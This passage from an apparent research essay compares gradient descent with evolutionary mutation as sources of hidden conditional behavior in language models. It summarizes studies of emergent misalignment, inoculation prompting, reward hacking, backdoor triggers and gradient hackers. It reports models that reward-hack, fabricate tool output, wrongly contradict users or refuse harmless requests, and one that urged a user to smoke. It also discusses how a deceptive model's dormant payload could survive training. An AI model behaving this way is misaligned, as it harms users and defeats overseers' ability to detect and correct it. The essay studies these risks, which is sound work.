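*Inoculation prompting hides misalignment* gives two possible explanations for such results. The prompt may account for the bad answers, so the model learns nothing harmful, or the model may become as misaligned as it otherwise would, but only when the prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, give evidence for the second. They argue that any fixed pattern in the training data can become a condition for whatever the model learns, and that learning the conditional version reduces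 the pressure to learn a general one.

In some of their experiments, training under an irrelevant prompt also reduced emergent misalignment, as did training under one standard system prompt and testing under another. But in an experiment that taught models to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts did not suppress either trait. Riché and Warncke conclude that a learned condition explains part of inoculation's benefit in at least some cases, but they can't say how much.

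Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to teach Llama-3.3-70B that reward hacking is acceptable by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that said so, then rewarded it for hacking on coding problems with incorrect tests. The model approved of reward hacking when asked, but became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. Inoculation prompts during training reduced misalignment to about the level of models that never learned to hack. In contrast, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

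If inoculation worked only by making hacking seem acceptable, the documents should have helped too. Their failure gives some support to the idea that the prompt acts as a gate, but Jose and Stastny prefer the explanation that the documents changed what the model said about hacking without breaking an older association between hacking and misalignment.

The conditional effect is often weaker when the model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues prompted models either to answer trivia questions falsely or to write insecure code for teaching purposes. They then trained each model on either its own answers or another model's. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when given the original prompt (or, for the insecure code, a similar one).

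| Model and training data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

A gradient explanation fits most of the results in the table. If a model already tends to give these answers under the prompt, the loss starts low and training has little to change. In a follow-up experiment, Dubiński and colleagues sorted training answers into five levels by how unlikely the model was to give them before training. Misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 under the inoculation prompt rose from 0.2% with the most likely answers to 8.7% with those at the fourth level. Qwen3-32B showed the same trend there, so its row in the table is hard to explain.

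Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on another model's answers, it showed 3.1% misalignment with the reasoning included and 6.3% with it removed. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models trained on their own outputs and reasoned throughout, which may partly explain why inoculation worked so well for them.

### Accidental cues in ordinary training data

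In these experiments, researchers looking for misalignment supplied the harmful data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports unintended triggers in models whose developers were only trying to make them useful. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many data sets, each meant to teach one behavior, and a model can learn to choose its behavior based on whatever happens to distinguish one set from the others. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

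To find such cases, Murray and colleagues built an automated search that combines features of prompts and keeps the combinations that produce the most inappropriate responses. They searched for five kinds of failure, including refusing harmless requests and contradicting users who were right. The search returned 75 prompts for each model and failure. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of its prompts, and Opus 4.5 did so on 9%. The search selected these prompts because they cause failures, so the rates don't show how often users would see the problem.

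The causes are easier to trace in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. It sometimes writes code when a user asks an ordinary question in very formal language. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in a single coding data set. The formatting of a math problem can also change how the model answers. In one math data set, 23% of the prompts use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other math sets. About 65% of the answers in the first set use a Python algebra tool that Tülu 3 can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other math problems without changing their content, the model tried to use the tool 50% more often, made up the tool's output and got fewer answers right.

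The strongest causal evidence concerns inventions. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 training examples contain a question about when someone invented something they did not invent, with a target answer that corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 also learned to deny true inventions, including Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. The models denied true inventions less often when the researchers removed the corrections or added questions about real inventions with accurate answers.

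The form of the question was enough to predict a denial in those 250 examples, so training put little pressure on the gate to depend on whether the claim was true. Like Khilar's decoys, the added questions penalized a gate that relied on form alone. Removing the larger data set that taught the model to challenge users also made it less likely to contradict them in general.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on the user when different users reward different behavior. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with simulated users, half of whom rewarded answers that satisfied short-term wishes. The models learned to treat the two groups differently. One model encouraged a validation-seeking user to take up smoking but suggested healthier ways to manage stress to a cautious user. The researchers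 put cues about the type of user in the prompts, but they did not train the models on target answers that depended on those cues, and safe answers could also earn high rewards.

In simulated therapy, where the prompt stated that some users were easily persuaded, larger models had a smaller gap in harmful behavior between these users and others (the rank correlation between model size and the gap was −0.84). In two other settings, models had to infer the type of user from the writing, and larger models had a larger gap (0.81 and 0.72). Larger models may be better at detecting a subtle cue, which would give training a stronger signal to use. But the settings also differed in other ways, including the role assigned to the model, which the researchers found also affected the results.

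### Gates that the loss did not require

Nobody designed a trigger in the recipe or insecure-code mixes, but the harmful answers came with one kind of prompt and the harmless answers with another, so a gate lowered the loss just as it did in Khilar's backdoor. The models could presumably already recognize fish, code and LaTeX. Dubiński and colleagues cite work that found internal features of a misaligned character in language models. If that character was available before fine-tuning, training mainly had to connect it to a cue, and these results are no better evidence of coordinated change than planted backdoors are.

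Training went beyond what the data rewarded in two ways. First, the payload was broader than the examples required, since no recipe rewarded a harmful answer about boredom on a fishing trip. This may be because a general tendency is often easier to learn than a narrow one. Second, the gate was unnecessary in Saxena's experiment without benign data, because every training example contained the tags and a model that gave harmful answers everywhere would have had the same loss.

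Fortuna's digital organisms also often responded to differences in their input, although nothing had selected for it. Both kinds of system can contain gates they don't need for their score, when their parts already respond to the input.

A payload is harder to produce without rewarding it. In each of these experiments, training rewarded some version of the unwanted behavior while the cue, or something like it, was present. The deceptive model that safety researchers worry about would behave well in every training example, so rewarded bad behavior could not produce its payload or link that payload to its trigger.

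## Where small gradient steps are a disadvantage

Mutation can make large changes and changes that nothing rewards. This gives four reasons to think that gradient descent is less likely than mutation to produce hidden conditional behavior, though each applies to only some behaviors.

### Triggers that never appear in training

If no training example contains the trigger, the model's signal for it is zero on every example, so the gradient on the weight linking the trigger to the payload is also zero, however large the error. The weight keeps its small random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. At a step size of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, which are typical for language models, the weight loses 0.003% of its value per step, so about 5% remains after 100,000 steps.

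Mutation keeps changing genes that are not under selection. A variant that has an effect in one environment and none in another is *conditionally neutral*. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* explains that such variants can become common by drift while they have no effect, and selection can act on them when the environment changes.

This hidden variation can speed up later adaptation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which bacterial populations accumulated harmless mutations in the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein. When researchers began selecting for green fluorescence, these populations adapted faster than populations without the extra mutations. *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* recounts a similar experiment on RNA enzymes, in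 which populations with a lot of hidden variation adapted six times faster.

But in both experiments, most of the adaptation came from selection for the new function after the environment changed. Drift alone is unlikely to produce a complete response to a cue that has never appeared. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, a line of descent has about a 1% chance of acquiring one particular neutral mutation in a million generations, and about a 0.01% chance of acquiring two.

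Mutation also damages responses that go unused. Visser, Alborn and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*, studied a wasp that makes fat if it grew up in a lean host but not if the host was fat. They then simulated populations of 10,000 individuals in which a gene network controlled such a switch. When the hosts were always fat, the switch soon decayed until it was right only half the time, no better than leaving fat production off. When lean hosts returned about once every 100 generations, accuracy dropped at first but recovered to above 90% over about 100,000 generations. Even one return every 1,000 generations kept accuracy above 75% in the long run.

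Selection for other traits can remove an unused response too. Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, tested 12 populations of *E. coli* that had gone 50,000 generations without antibiotics. Average susceptibility to 15 antibiotics nearly doubled in the first 2,000 generations, then rose by only about another 36%. Six of the populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher, yet they hadn't lost significantly more resistance. Lamrabet and colleagues conclude that most of the loss was a side effect of mutations that helped the bacteria grow.

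Gradient descent has similar side effects because the same weights process many different inputs. Training can change a model's response to a cue that never appears in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code or harmful advice, then scored how harmful their answers were to 822 unrelated questions. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far the model's internal activity on each question was from its average on the training prompts. Questions closer to that average later received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single questions.

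When Li and colleagues added even one or a few random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, the harmfulness scores for a question had an average spread of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Nobody had trained the models to respond to these tokens, and distance from the training data didn't predict which ones affected the scores.

A model can therefore respond to a trigger that training never included. But training rewarded harmful answers in these experiments too, so they don't show a payload arising from training on good behavior alone.

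### Getting across a valley

Gradient descent with very small, exact steps never increases the loss, so it stops where any further improvement would require first getting worse. A population could eventually get past such a point. Actual training may also get past it, because each step uses a random batch of examples, the steps can be large, and a big network may offer a way around.

One common theory treats batch noise like heat, which occasionally gives a particle enough energy to cross a barrier. If B is the batch size, η the step size and ΔE the height of the barrier, the average escape time τ follows

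ln τ = constant + c·ΔE·B/η,

where c depends on how noisy the examples are. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on a linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. From a random start, it learned both within about 10 passes through the data. To trap it, they raised the weight decay until the weaker feature disappeared, then lowered it again. The trapped network took about 5,500 passes to recover the feature. In separate runs at five step sizes, ln τ rose almost exactly in a straight line with B/η.

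The measurements are more convincing than the explanation. According to the equation Ersoy and Wiesner use to locate the barrier, the weaker feature contributes about 0.34 to the penalized loss once the network has learned it, compared with 0.32 in the trapped state. If so, the network crossed a barrier to reach a slightly worse state.

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, proved nearly the opposite for the same type of network. When the step size and weight decay are small enough, batch noise can make the network lose a feature but cannot make it gain one. Ersoy and Wiesner's weight decay was fairly large, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But Wang and Jacot's proof contradicts the heat theory, in which noise can push a network across a barrier in either direction.

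The earlier penalized model of a gate and a payload link shows why batch noise may not help. When both weights start at 0.01, they shrink even on examples with the trigger, and examples without it don't increase them either, so no sequence of batches can move them across the valley. The noise in each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight, so it is weakest when both are small. The size of a random mutation doesn't depend on the weights in this way.

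Noise can even favor simpler networks. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) shows that noise can draw training toward networks in which some units have vanished or duplicate each other. More noise strengthens this attraction, which can occur even at saddles and local maxima of the loss. This would make it harder to start building a gate from very small weights.

For squared error, the noise also tends to shrink as the loss does. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the escape rate then depends on the ratio of the loss at the top of the barrier to the loss at the bottom. Raising the loss from 0.5 to 0.5025 is therefore easy, but raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0026 is hard, although the increase is the same.

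Large steps can escape some valleys without noise. If a valley has curvature h and the step size is η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. With h = 10, any step size above 0.2 makes the weight overshoot the bottom by more each time, until it leaves the valley. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) shows this in a one-weight model, which escapes a sharp minimum and reaches a broader, better one. Batch noise also favors moves from sharp valleys to flat ones, as *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) calculates. But a gate that works only at very precise weight settings would be in a sharp valley too, so large steps could destroy it after training had built it.

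A landscape with many dimensions may have a path around a valley. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a study of more than 260,000 variants of a bacterial enzyme. The landscape had many local peaks, but many uphill paths led to the highest one.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree tensor networks, which can compute any logical formula that uses each input once. It proves that if the network can represent the target exactly, then any setting that does worse has a path to lower loss that never goes uphill. But the path can be almost level. For the parity of n inputs, the paper describes a halfway point from which moving a small distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). With 16 inputs and r = 0.1, the drop is at most a billionth of the constant. The proof leaves weight decay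 out of the loss, so it doesn't cover valleys that the penalty creates.

When the obstacle is a plateau, noise can prolong it. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained small transformers on strings that each had several possible answers and a two-character code showing which was correct. Every model at first ignored the code and learned to spread its guesses evenly over the possible answers. Its loss then stayed flat, often for thousands of steps, until it suddenly learned to use the code.

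More noise doesn't help with every obstacle. Raising the step size about sevenfold made the wait 3.6 times longer, and the smallest batches made it about 1.8 times longer for the same amount of data. If the models had been stuck in a valley, more noise should have shortened the wait, but curvature measurements during the wait showed a saddle with a very shallow way down. The figures are rough, because most settings had only one run and repeated runs varied a lot.

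*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) estimates that, in its experiments, larger steps sped up the escape from a plateau and gradient noise slowed it. Raising the step size also increased the noise, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

Accepting worse variants doesn't always help mutation. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) reviews proofs about search methods that sometimes accept them. This helps on some landscapes, but in one case it helps only in a narrow range and with carefully chosen settings. Still, mutation has an advantage over gradient descent with small steps when a penalty makes both parts useless until they are fairly strong.

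### When a general solution is easier

Suppose every training example is a medical question followed by bad advice. A model that gives bad advice on every topic fits these examples as well as one that gives it only on medical questions. If limiting bad advice to medical questions is harder to learn than giving it on every topic, gradient descent should favor the model that gives it on every topic.

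Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* by fine-tuning a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. When they added good advice on other topics, the model still became generally misaligned if a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Diluting the bad advice at a ratio of one to twelve removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

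An explicit penalty worked better. Soligo and colleagues penalized the fine-tuned model when its predicted probabilities on other topics differed from the original model's, as measured by *KL divergence*. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

They then compared narrow and general solutions, using either a single vector added inside the model or a LoRA change of one of two sizes. They called a solution efficient if it reached a low loss with a small change to the model. To measure this, they scaled each change up and down and recorded the training loss. The narrow solutions usually had to be larger to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general solutions.

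To measure stability, they mixed each learned change x with random noise y at right angles to it,

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where a larger ε means more noise. At every noise level they tried, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. They also took narrow models, removed the KL penalty and kept training on the bad medical advice. These models became generally misaligned.

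That last result is the strongest evidence. The narrow models' poorer fit to the medical data isn't surprising, since the penalty constrained them. But after Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty, ordinary training moved the narrow models to the other solution. If a high barrier separated the two solutions, the models should have stayed narrow.

Someone in the discussion under the post suggested that the loss is higher because a gate sometimes misses. Suppose a general model gives every target answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model might give 52% when its gate works but only 0.1% when it doesn't. If the gate misses 2% of the time, the narrow model's average loss is 0.78. A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so the gate shouldn't miss often. Nobody in the discussion had measured how often it does.

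Another commenter reported that teaching a model a new personality takes less data and training than teaching it to give good answers only after a password. That fits the idea that a gate has to be learned separately. But in Saxena's experiments on harmful medical advice, the model learned a gate even though training didn't penalize misbehavior elsewhere. Every training prompt in those experiments included the same two tags, which gave the gate a fixed cue to detect, much narrower than the category "medical".

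Training doesn't always produce a more general rule, either. Lelle expected one because a small LoRA change should store it more compactly than an exact phrase, but that model learned "RFC" instead.

The general solution may also be less general than its name suggests. The misalignment that Li and colleagues measured weakened with distance from the training data, so similarity to that data was in effect a gradual trigger. When they rewrote the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

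Other researchers had found that models trained on different harmful data represent misalignment in nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues found similar directions for medical and financial advice, with an average cosine of 0.77 in an Olmo model, but the cosine between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misalignment from about 4% to 15%. So harmful data sets don't all seem to lead to the same "be evil" solution.

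Superficial properties of the data can also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately, but a difference in answer length explained most of the effect. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

None of this is specific to gradient descent. If the general solution has a lower loss, selection on the same loss would favor it too. Mutation would also do less damage to a solution that tolerates random changes. In Visser and colleagues' simulations, the gene networks became more robust to mutation over time.

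### Removing structure that raises the loss

Beren Millidge argues that gradient descent would quickly remove a gradient hacker, a structure inside a model that steers the model's own training. If the hacker makes the model give a wrong answer, gradient descent computes how each weight contributed to the error, then changes all the contributing weights at once. The same step weakens the hacker's inputs, internal calculations and influence on the rest of the network.

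Millidge also points out that gradient descent, in ordinary supervised training, doesn't carry credit from one step to the next, so a part can't survive by raising the loss now in return for lowering it later. Millidge adds that it uses only the slope at the current weights. If a tripwire made the loss jump whenever training changed part of the hacker, a genetic algorithm would reject any variant that set it off. Gradient descent would take the step anyway, and later steps would reduce the damage.

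A genetic algorithm also selects variants by their overall score, so it can keep a harmful part that comes with a useful change. Millidge tried to build small gradient hackers by hand for gradient descent and failed, though he admits this may reflect a lack of imagination.

Selection also has almost no effect on traits that lower fitness by less than about one over the population size, a threshold that *Q&A: Evolutionary capacitance* describes as sharp. In a population of 10,000, a structure that lowers fitness by 0.001% could therefore persist almost as if it were neutral. Gradient descent has no such threshold, but it still removes a structure slowly when the gradient against it is small.

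Small gradient steps are a disadvantage in very flat regions, which Millidge treats as an exception. If a structure of strength s raises the loss by ½hs², each step of gradient descent with step size η reduces s by a fraction ηh. With η = 0.01 and h = 1, s halves in about 70 steps. If h is one millionth, a million steps reduce s by only about 1%. Millidge notes that optimizers that adjust for curvature would reduce this problem.

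Weight decay would also remove the structure, because it shrinks weights at a rate that doesn't depend on the slope of the loss. A decay of 0.1 at the same step size would remove half of the structure in about 700 steps if its weights didn't help lower the loss. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* proves a related result for tree tensor networks, in which weight decay removes excess structure exponentially fast. But that result applies to structure that doesn't affect the output on any input, and a dormant backdoor does affect the output when its trigger appears.

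A dormant backdoor doesn't raise the loss if its payload stays off on every training example, so the ordinary gradient doesn't remove it either. The same would be true of a hidden payload in a deceptive model that behaved perfectly throughout training. Training can still weaken a dormant backdoor through weight decay or changes to shared weights, as happened when Souly and colleagues continued training their backdoored models on clean text.

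Mutation eventually destroys unused structure, usually in one step rather than gradually as weight decay does. If a mutation at any of 100 sites would break the structure, and each site mutates at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per generation, a lineage keeps it for about a million generations on average.

Millidge also lists ways real training departs from ideal gradient descent. Engineers often limit the size of gradients, which could slow the removal of a structure with very large weights. They also average gradients over a batch, so effects on different examples could cancel. Some networks contain operations that gradients can't pass through. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions influence the data it trains on next, so it could affect its later training without blocking any gradient.

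### Which behaviors each argument covers

The table shows which kinds of conditional behavior each argument makes less likely under gradient descent, and which it leaves possible.

| Argument | Less likely | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| An absent trigger gives no gradient | A new, specific link from a cue that activates nothing during training | A response that spreads from similar inputs or through shared weights |
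| Descent stops before a valley | A gate and payload that both start weak and cost more than they gain until they are stronger | A behavior that already lowers the loss when faint, such as most planted triggers |
| A general solution is easier | A narrow payload when training doesn't penalize it elsewhere and the cue is a broad topic | A payload that training penalizes outside the trigger, or one tied to a fixed, distinctive cue |
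| Descent removes costly structure | A payload that sometimes appears during training and raises the loss | A payload that stays off throughout training, or one whose cost is too small to remove in time |
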